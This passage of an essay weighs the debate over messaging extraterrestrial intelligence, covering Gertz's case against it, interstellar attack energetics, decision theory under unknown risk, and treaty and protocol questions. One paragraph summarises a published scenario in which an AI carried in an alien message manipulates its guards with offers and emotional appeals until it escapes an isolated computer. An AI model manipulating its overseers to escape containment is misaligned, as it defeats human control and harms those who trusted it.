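| Zoo hypothesis | Perhaps contact, if Earth has to ask first |
| Aliens are hiding out of fear | Probably no reply, and it might attract whatever they fear |
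| One civilisation destroys the others | It might reveal Earth to the destroyer |

Michael Hart argued for the first explanation in 1975, writing, "they are not here; therefore they do not exist". Gray (2016), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, points out that this assumes interstellar travel is feasible, settlers would fill the galaxy quickly, Earth would be among the worlds they settle, and they would stay for millions or billions of years. Gray also argues that Fermi questioned whether interstellar travel is practical, not whether aliens exist. If such travel is impractical, METI would be much safer than Gertz fears.

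Evidence favours one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first. All five explanations would lead us to expect roughly the silence that astronomers have found, so someone who thought the zoo hypothesis twice as likely as a destroyer before the first radio search should still think so. The silence is evidence against a galaxy crowded with civilisations that signal openly, but only weak evidence, because astronomers have searched so little of the range of possible signals.

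The zoo hypothesis works only if every civilisation that could reach Earth obeys the same rule against contact, whereas a destroyer could act alone. Gertz says that one or a few bad actors could displace all the peaceful civilisations. That makes the zoo hypothesis look fragile, though a powerful enough civilisation might enforce the rule. If there is a destroyer, it must have missed Earth or left it alone throughout the long history of life here.

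Gertz also treats the silence as a possible warning. If older civilisations are afraid to transmit, he says, "perhaps they have good reason to be", and the youngest should not go first. But humans know of no danger and still hardly ever transmit, because messages are expensive, few people care and some are worried. An alien who concluded from Earth's silence that humans knew of a danger would be wrong, and Gertz could be making the same mistake about aliens.

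### Could anyone attack from so far away?

METI advocates also say that even a hostile civilisation could not harm us across interstellar distances. Gertz agrees that nobody would come here for food, water or minerals, and he doubts that living aliens would spend generations travelling here to bomb us. But he says they could send a weapon by itself. He suggests a bullet-sized projectile carrying a self-replicating pathogen or "grey goo" (microscopic machines that turn their surroundings into copies of themselves), or a "fairly small" object moving at a large fraction of the speed of light.

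To show what speed can do, he says the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs was travelling at only about 6 miles (9.7 kilometres) a second. That is too slow, because Earth's gravity alone would bring an object falling from far away to at least 11.2 kilometres a second. *Assessments of the energy, mass and size of the Chicxulub Impactor* (Durand-Manterola and Cordero-Tercero, 2014) uses 12.6 to 40.7 kilometres a second for asteroids. The mistake hardly affects his point, because all these speeds are tiny compared with the speed of light.

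An object moving at speed v has a kinetic energy per kilogram of (γ − 1)c², where c is the speed of light and γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). At a tenth of the speed of light, γ is about 1.005 and each kilogram carries about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ joules. One tonne would hit with about twice the energy of the largest nuclear bomb ever exploded. About 60 tonnes would match the world's nuclear arsenal, which Korhonen puts at 6.5 billion tonnes of TNT.

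Killing off most of the planet's species would take far more. Durand-Manterola and Cordero-Tercero estimate that the dinosaur-killing impact released between 1.3 × 10²⁴ and 5.8 × 10²⁵ joules. At a tenth of the speed of light, where each kilogram carries 4.5 × 10¹⁴ joules, matching that energy would take a projectile of 2.9 million to 130 million tonnes. A solid iron ball of that mass would be roughly 90 to 310 metres across, too large to call fairly small. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, 2,400 to 106,000 tonnes would be enough. Energy is only a rough guide to the damage, because a very fast object would break up and throw out debris differently from a slow one. A much smaller attack could still wreck a civilisation.

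The attacker would have to supply all that energy. Even the lower figure is about 2,000 years of humanity's present energy use. Supplying it might be easy for a very advanced civilisation, because a Sun-like star emits that much in about three thousandths of a second. Aliens who captured a millionth of their star's light would need between an hour and two days to collect enough for the impact, if they wasted none of it. They would still have to hit a planet from light-years away. Korhonen estimates that a telescope like Hubble might spot an incoming probe of a known design, travelling at 12 per cent of the speed of light, only 12 to 24 hours before impact.

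The bullet needs much less energy, but at a tenth of the speed of light, a ten-gram bullet would hit the atmosphere with the energy of about a thousand tonnes of TNT and destroy its cargo. It would have to carry equipment for braking or travel slowly. At the speed of the Voyager probes, the trip from Luyten's Star would take about 200,000 years. A pathogen would also have to infect Earth's organisms, and its designers could hardly know enough about them without samples. Grey goo, if it is possible to make, would not require that knowledge. A probe already in the solar system could attack most easily, by pushing a comet or asteroid towards Earth.

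So an attack across such distances would be slow and take a lot of resources, but distance does not rule it out. Gertz is right that the claim made by advocates of messaging is too strong, though the weapons he describes would be harder to use than he suggests.

### Would an attack make sense?

Cortellesi says that a distant attacker could not know what it was attacking. By the time aliens 1,000 light-years away received one of our messages, humanity might be extinct or might have settled twenty planetary systems. Korhonen calculates that if the galaxy held a million evenly spread civilisations, they would be about 200 light-years apart on average. An attacker's information would then be at least 400 years old when its weapon arrived, because the signal would take 200 years to reach the attacker and the weapon at least as long to travel back.

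Korhonen argues that such an attacker would fear retaliation. To escape it, the attacker must identify all the important targets, hit them, permanently destroy the victim's ability to strike back, and avoid provoking any other civilisation. If each step has a 95 per cent chance of success, the chance of retaliation is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 per cent, and it rises to 34 per cent if each step has a 90 per cent chance. A few survivors could eventually become dangerous again. Korhonen says 5,000 people multiplying at 1 per cent a year would reach seven billion in little more than 700 years. The correct figure is about 1,400, but that is still short for a civilisation planning for its long-term safety.

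This is a good reason to doubt that a cautious civilisation would attack as soon as it heard from Earth. Korhonen acknowledges that it is a weaker reason if the civilisation is too advanced to fear retaliation or regards killing other species as a duty. The uncertainty could even encourage an early attack. He compares a paranoid listener with the United States between 1945 and the first Soviet bomb, when each year of waiting brought the Soviet Union closer to being able to retaliate. The United States did wait, but that is only one case, and it involved human decision-makers.

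The probes Gertz describes could show an attacker what humans can do today, because they would be in the solar system. But an attacker with such a probe would not need a message to find Earth. Cortellesi's argument is therefore strongest for listeners who have no other source of information about us, and a message would matter most to them.

He also argues that old, hostile civilisations nearby have had plenty of time to find and destroy life on Earth, which has shown signs of it for billions of years. Korhonen adds that waiting until the victims had developed technology would be foolish. This is reasonable evidence against nearby civilisations that destroy every living planet they can find. It is weaker evidence against one that worries only about technology, since attacking every planet with microbes would take a great deal of effort and mostly remove no threat. Earth's survival is also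 less reassuring than it looks, because only people on a planet that has been spared can ask whether such civilisations exist.

### Messages that do harm

A hostile civilisation might be able to do harm with a message alone. Hippke and Learned (2018), in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*, argue that nobody could make a complex message safe with certainty. Reading it might require running its instructions on a computer, if only to decompress it. They imagine a message containing an AI, which cautious scientists run on an isolated computer on the Moon, with bombs ready to destroy it. The AI offers a cure for cancer in return for a little more computing power, or appeals to a guard whose daughter is dying, and eventually someone lets it out. Hippke and Learned think escape is certain in the long run if there is some chance of it in every period, but this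 assumes that the chance does not shrink towards zero and that nobody ends the experiment first. They judge the overall risk very small and strongly encourage people to read any message that arrives. METI could increase the risk by prompting someone to send such a message, but astronomers who only listen could receive one too, so if Gertz counts this danger against METI, he must also count it against the searches he supports.

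## Deciding when the risk is unknown, and who may decide

Gertz builds much of his case on the fact that nobody can calculate how likely a message is to bring harm. He writes that all anyone can know about the risk is that it "lies somewhere between zero and one hundred percent". He was answering Adam Korbitz, who had argued that since we know nothing about aliens, we have no reason to think METI inherently risky. Gertz compares this to walking into the woods knowing nothing about fungi and eating whichever mushroom looks delicious, and to playing Russian roulette with an unknown number of bullets.

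Both comparisons assume more knowledge than Gertz says he has. We know that some mushrooms kill people and that there is other food. A Russian roulette player knows that the gun can kill and that there is little to win. With METI, the possible benefits are as unknown as the harms, and Gertz admits that we can't tell "how bad or wonderful that outcome might be". Someone who knows equally little about both has no more reason to keep quiet than to transmit. Korbitz's argument is no better, because a lack of evidence means little when nobody has been able to collect any.

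We also know slightly more than Gertz's range suggests. A message can't do harm unless somebody receives it, so the chance of harm can't be higher than the chance of detection. The maximum risk is therefore much lower for one faint message to one star than for a plan to send powerful messages to thousands of stars.

Gertz needs a further premise to conclude from our ignorance of the risk that we should stay silent. That premise could be that a bad outcome would be permanent, that waiting would teach us something, or that the senders have no right to impose even a small risk on everyone else. He uses all three, but he doesn't separate them from the argument from ignorance.

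### Three policies for an unknown risk

Haqq-Misra (2018), in *Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth*, writes the value of sending a message as

U = p⟨M⟩ − C

where p is the chance that aliens detect it, ⟨M⟩ is the expected value of their response to humanity, and C is the cost of transmitting. The dispute is mainly about whether ⟨M⟩ is positive or negative.

An expected value weights each outcome by its probability, so ⟨M⟩ could be negative even if most aliens are friendly. If there were a 99 per cent chance of a response worth +1 and a 1 per cent chance of one worth −1,000, ⟨M⟩ would be about −9. One reason to give the worst case extra weight is that extinction would permanently end everything humanity might do, whereas humans might eventually discover for themselves much of what aliens could teach them. But contact might also save us. According to Cortellesi, Zaitsev argued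 that a species that never reaches out could die of apathy and isolation.

Haqq-Misra describes three policies, each based on a different assumption about ⟨M⟩.

| Policy | Assumed value of ⟨M⟩ | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Precautionary malevolence | Negative | Don't transmit until a search finds aliens |
| Assumed benevolence | Zero or positive | Transmit if the expected benefit exceeds the cost |
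| Preliminary neutrality | Zero | Listen, and let anyone who will pay transmit, until either succeeds |

He proposes the third himself. Once anyone discovers aliens, he would suspend all transmissions so that the world could discuss what to do. But if the discovery is a reply to one of our messages, the aliens already know about Earth, and the suspension comes too late to stop whatever the message started. Setting ⟨M⟩ to zero is a strong assumption, since it means the possible harms and benefits exactly cancel. The assumption also makes every transmission a loss equal to its cost, so a private sponsor would need some motive other than the hope of a good reply.

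### A proof that fails

Haqq-Misra also claims to prove that nobody can work out the sign of ⟨M⟩ before finding aliens. The proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given computer program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no single method can do this correctly for every program. Mathematicians call such problems undecidable, and they usually prove that another problem is undecidable by showing that a method for solving it would also solve the halting problem.

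Haqq-Misra imagines a machine that takes in everything we know and reports that contact would be good, that it would be bad, or that the evidence is insufficient. He then adds a second machine that halts only if the first answers "good" or "bad". Determining whether we can settle the METI question is then equivalent to determining whether the second machine halts, and he concludes that the question is undecidable.

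This argument shows that someone who could solve the halting problem could tell whether the first machine reaches a verdict, but the proof needs the reverse. Easy questions would pass the same test. One can write a program that halts only if 7 is prime, but that doesn't make it hard to find out whether 7 is prime.

Undecidability also applies only to problems with infinitely many cases. "Would contact benefit humanity?" is a single question with a fixed answer, so either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" is correct. We don't know which, but this is ordinary ignorance that evidence can reduce.

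The claim that still stands, which Haqq-Misra credits to Alan Penny, is that perhaps only the discovery of aliens would show whether contact is good or bad for us. Even a discovery might not be enough if all we received was a steady tone that nobody could interpret. But we would learn something without any contact if we found the ruins of several civilisations that had all died at the same stage.

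Haqq-Misra concludes that "learn first, then act" can't justify a moratorium on METI. But he makes an exception for a successful search, which is what Gertz wants people to wait for.

### What waiting is worth

Someone who waits can still transmit later, but a message can't be taken back once it is sent. Suppose, for illustration, that contact is equally likely to be worth +100 or −100 to humanity, that transmitting takes no resources and the message is sure to arrive, and that listening first has a 10 per cent chance of revealing which value is correct. Transmitting now and never transmitting both have an expected value of zero. Someone who listens first has a 5 per cent chance of learning that contact would be good, and can then transmit and gain 100. If they learn that contact would be bad, they stay silent, and if they learn nothing, their expected value is still zero. Listening first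 is therefore worth 0.05 × 100 = 5, minus any loss from the delay.

Waiting makes sense even for an optimist. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance of gaining 100 and a 40 per cent chance of losing 100. Transmitting at once has an expected value of 20, but listening first raises it to 24 because it cuts the chance of loss from 40 to 36 per cent. Transmitting at once would be better only if the delay destroyed more than a sixth of that value. A few decades seem unlikely to do that, since a round trip takes decades anyway and, as Gertz says, the stars "are not going anywhere on human timescales".

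Haqq-Misra's complaint has some force if listening is very unlikely to reveal what aliens want. Waiting would then bring almost no benefit, and even a small loss from delay would outweigh it. Gertz wants people to listen for "decades if not centuries or longer" and doesn't say what finding would end the wait. A moratorium without such a condition is a ban, and a reviewer could reasonably ask its supporters to say what would end it.

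Senders who wait could also learn more about a particular star. Centauri Dreams suggested using large telescopes to look for signs of life in the atmospheres of nearby planets before anyone transmits. It also described tiny laser-driven probes that might launch by mid-century and could reach Luyten's Star in 62 years. Their data would take another 12 years to come back, arriving in the 2120s. It might show whether anyone lived there, but probably not how they would respond to us. The laser would have to point at or near the star, and Cortellesi asks whether a ban on METI would also forbid these probes.

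### Who should speak first?

If every civilisation only listens, as in Zaitsev's SETI paradox, none will hear from another. Vakoch thinks the younger civilisation should transmit first because, in Haqq-Misra's summary of Vakoch's 2011 argument, advanced aliens may neither leak radio signals nor send any towards us.

Vakoch has also argued that older civilisations are better placed than we are to decipher a strange message. Light takes so long to travel between stars that a conversation allows few exchanges, so it makes sense for the more experienced side to do the difficult part. In *Trust Me, I Know Exactly What's Out There!* (Cato Unbound, 2014), Brin said this might be the first cogent argument for METI, although he thought it failed. One problem is that a civilisation good at reading beginners' messages should also be good at writing messages beginners can read. It could also announce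 itself with a simple beacon that needs no deciphering.

Gertz's answer, that the youngest civilisation should not transmit first, wouldn't necessarily keep everyone quiet for ever. A civilisation that had been listening for a million years could be fairly sure that it was no longer the youngest and could then transmit, so the paradox arises only if older civilisations stay silent too.

*The Search for Technosignatures* gives a game-theoretic argument for attacking anyone who sends a signal. If players can't judge each other's strength or intentions, and annihilation outweighs anything contact could bring, the best strategy is to hide and immediately attack the source of any signal. If every player does this, none can do better by changing its strategy alone. But METI advocates dispute the assumption that no benefit could outweigh the danger. The strategy also requires an attack that won't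 provoke retaliation, and Korhonen's calculations suggest that an attacker could rarely be confident of that.

Vakoch's 2016 letter to *Nature Physics*, "In defence of METI", replied to a critical article by Mark Buchanan. By Cortellesi's account, Vakoch presents METI as an experiment that tests whether a deliberate signal will draw a reply, and attributes objections to psychological biases. When the letter appeared, he told Inside Outer Space that METI International also wanted more telescopes to watch for alien laser pulses, each of which would cost a few tens of thousands of dollars to equip.

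The argument that METI is an experiment addresses the charge that it is unscientific, but it doesn't show that METI is ethical. Medical experiments also test hypotheses, and they still need participants' consent.

### Do the objections apply to listening?

Cortellesi has his own version of the SETI paradox. He argues that aliens might notice pollution or city lights as well as messages, so SETI is pointless unless at least one alien civilisation lets such signs show. He also claims that "Every single viable case against METI reduces to one against SETI".

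This is too strong, because SETI needs some alien civilisation to be visible but doesn't need Earth to transmit. The signals reaching us now left their stars years ago, and nothing we send can affect them. Listening without transmitting is therefore coherent, though it may be free-riding.

Some objections apply to both METI and listening. Stephen Hawking thought that humanity should mature before making contact, and both Cortellesi and Haqq-Misra reply that a species unready for contact has little reason to search for it. Gertz's main objections apply only to METI. Listening tells nobody where Earth is, and it leaves the decision about replying open. His complaint that METI has no plan for receiving an answer can't apply to listeners, since receiving is all they do. Cortellesi himself calls METI a commons problem, in which individuals "may decide the course of history for all concerned".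 Merely listening doesn't make that decision for anyone else.

### Consent, free speech and trade

Gertz objects that METI advocates presume to speak for humanity while giving everyone else no say in whether to transmit or what the message contains. *The Search for Technosignatures* adds that the senders can't take responsibility for consequences that might arrive centuries later.

Careful senders would reduce this problem but not remove it. If 20 groups could each send a powerful message that would be a mistake to send, and each independently had a 5 per cent chance of misjudging the danger, the chance that at least one would transmit is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. The most optimistic group decides for everybody, so a joint decision would be safer even if every group were competent and honest.

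If consent required everyone to agree, a single objector could block anything that put others at risk. Consent would therefore have to mean approval by a body that represents people, but future generations can't choose representatives. Gertz compares the senders to the first inhabitants of the Americas and Australia, who wiped out large animals that later generations never saw. Silence affects future people too, since they might have enjoyed a reply. But they could still send their own message and get an answer later, whereas they couldn't recall a message we had already sent.

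Some advocates of messaging say they are exercising their right to free speech. Gertz replies that this right doesn't cover provoking violence, and that aliens might take a message as a taunt. This would be a poor argument in an American court, where incitement means speech intended and likely to cause imminent lawbreaking. His better argument is that one country's constitution can't settle a matter that affects every country. Governments also license radio transmitters regardless of what people say over them, so they could limit a transmitter's power without censoring the message.

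As a businessman, Gertz particularly dislikes the suggestion that we send aliens the whole internet. He says information may be the only thing worth trading between stars, and humanity would be giving all of its information away. He would offer samples of Beethoven, Balinese gamelan and the Beatles, with Maxwell's equations "but not yet Einstein", and let the aliens barter for the rest. Aliens far older than us would presumably already know the physics, so our art might be more valuable to them. Because a free sample is still a message, this argument concerns what to send, not whether to send anything.

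### What the First Protocol says

Gertz writes that the First Protocol "explicitly" forbids METI. The protocol is the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning Activities Following the Detection of Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1989), a voluntary agreement among researchers. Under its eighth principle, nobody should send a "response" to a signal, or to any other sign of aliens, before international consultations. A message to a star where nothing has been detected is not a response, so the text doesn't forbid METI. Gertz quotes the principle correctly, but he infers the ban by adding that what applies after a detection "must surely apply before".

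The inference is reasonable, and the Academy once made much the same connection. In 1996 it sent 63 governments a position paper, *A Decision Process for Examining the Possibility of Sending Communications*, which says that unprompted messages "raise essentially the same question" as replies. The paper included the Academy's *Draft Declaration of Principles Concerning Sending Communications with Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1995), which remained a draft but would have supported Gertz's case much better. It says that states should not send any communication to aliens before international consultations, or cooperate with anyone else's attempt to do so. The UN General Assembly would consider making the decision, and the public would see the message in advance. The Academy presented both declarations to the UN's committee on outer space in 2000, which is probably why Gertz gives that year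 for the First Protocol.

The Academy revised the 1989 declaration in 2010 and again in 2026. The reply clause caused most of the difficulty in the latest revision. Garrett, Denning and colleagues (2025), in *SETI Post-Detection Protocols*, report that their 2024 draft strengthened the 2010 wording and that the August 2025 draft offered a softer alternative. The final *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1 June 2026) says that nobody should reply until consultations through the UN and similar bodies have finished. A footnote calls METI before a detection a "separate and distinct subject" that the declaration does not address.

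A METI advocate can therefore send a first message without consulting anyone and still comply with the current declaration, even though the first message is the one that might reveal Earth. If somebody at Luyten's Star answers the 2017 message, however, the senders should, under the declaration, consult internationally before replying.

The declaration is also weak evidence of what the profession thinks. The International Academy of Astronautics (2026) announced that the update had involved more than 350 researchers and practitioners, but Garrett and colleagues say they invited more than 350 people to comment on the August 2025 draft and received 30 responses on its content.

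### Treaties and criminal penalties

In his follow-up paper, *Post-Detection SETI Protocols & METI* (2016), Gertz called METI "reckless endangerment of all mankind" and proposed making it a crime. The ban would cover deliberate signals to other stars if they were stronger than a television tower's. He suggested amending the Outer Space Treaty, passing national laws, and creating a committee of scientists and policymakers that would report to the UN Security Council. He named the International Court of Justice as an alternative to national courts, but it hears disputes between states and can't try individuals.

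He also argued that Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty already prohibits METI, because it requires consultation before any experiment that might harm Earth. This may be why he now calls METI illegal. But the article requires consultation only when a state has reason to believe that an activity in outer space could harmfully interfere with other states' space activities. Gertz concedes that the treaty doesn't explicitly cover transmissions from the ground and has no means of enforcement. When China blew up one of its own satellites in 2007 and left thousands of pieces of debris in orbit, other countries condemned it but imposed no penalty.

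Cortellesi calls the proposed ban "entirely unenforceable" and imagines armed police descending on amateur radio operators. Gertz doesn't expect anyone to be jailed, because he thinks the directors and staff of large transmitters would refuse to take part in a crime. He is probably right about powerful signals, since few facilities can send them and those depend on public money and licences. He would accept a treaty among the few countries that have such equipment, but any of them that stayed out could still transmit.

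Defining the offence would be harder. Ordinary spacecraft links are far stronger than television broadcasts, so guilt would depend on the sender's intent. A court might struggle to decide whether ESA's broadcast of *The Blue Danube* was a message to extraterrestrials.

Some of Gertz's other suggestions would avoid these problems. The US National Science Foundation could forbid METI at the telescopes it funds. Scientists, lawyers and diplomats could hold a conference like the one at Asilomar, California, in 1975, which produced voluntary guidelines for genetic engineering that researchers have largely followed. Cortellesi also wants guidelines and to discourage people from transmitting on their own. He would have SETI researchers agree on the rules before they approach policymakers, and would keep the rules lenient enough that senders would follow them.

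Gertz would require the Security Council to approve any message, so any one of its five permanent members could use its veto to keep the ban in place forever. The 1995 draft preferred the General Assembly, where no country has a veto. The Academy's position paper agreed with Gertz that policymakers should decide whether to send a message, but predicted that the UN would pay little attention until someone detected a signal. Thirty years after the draft, whoever controls a transmitter still makes that decision in practice.
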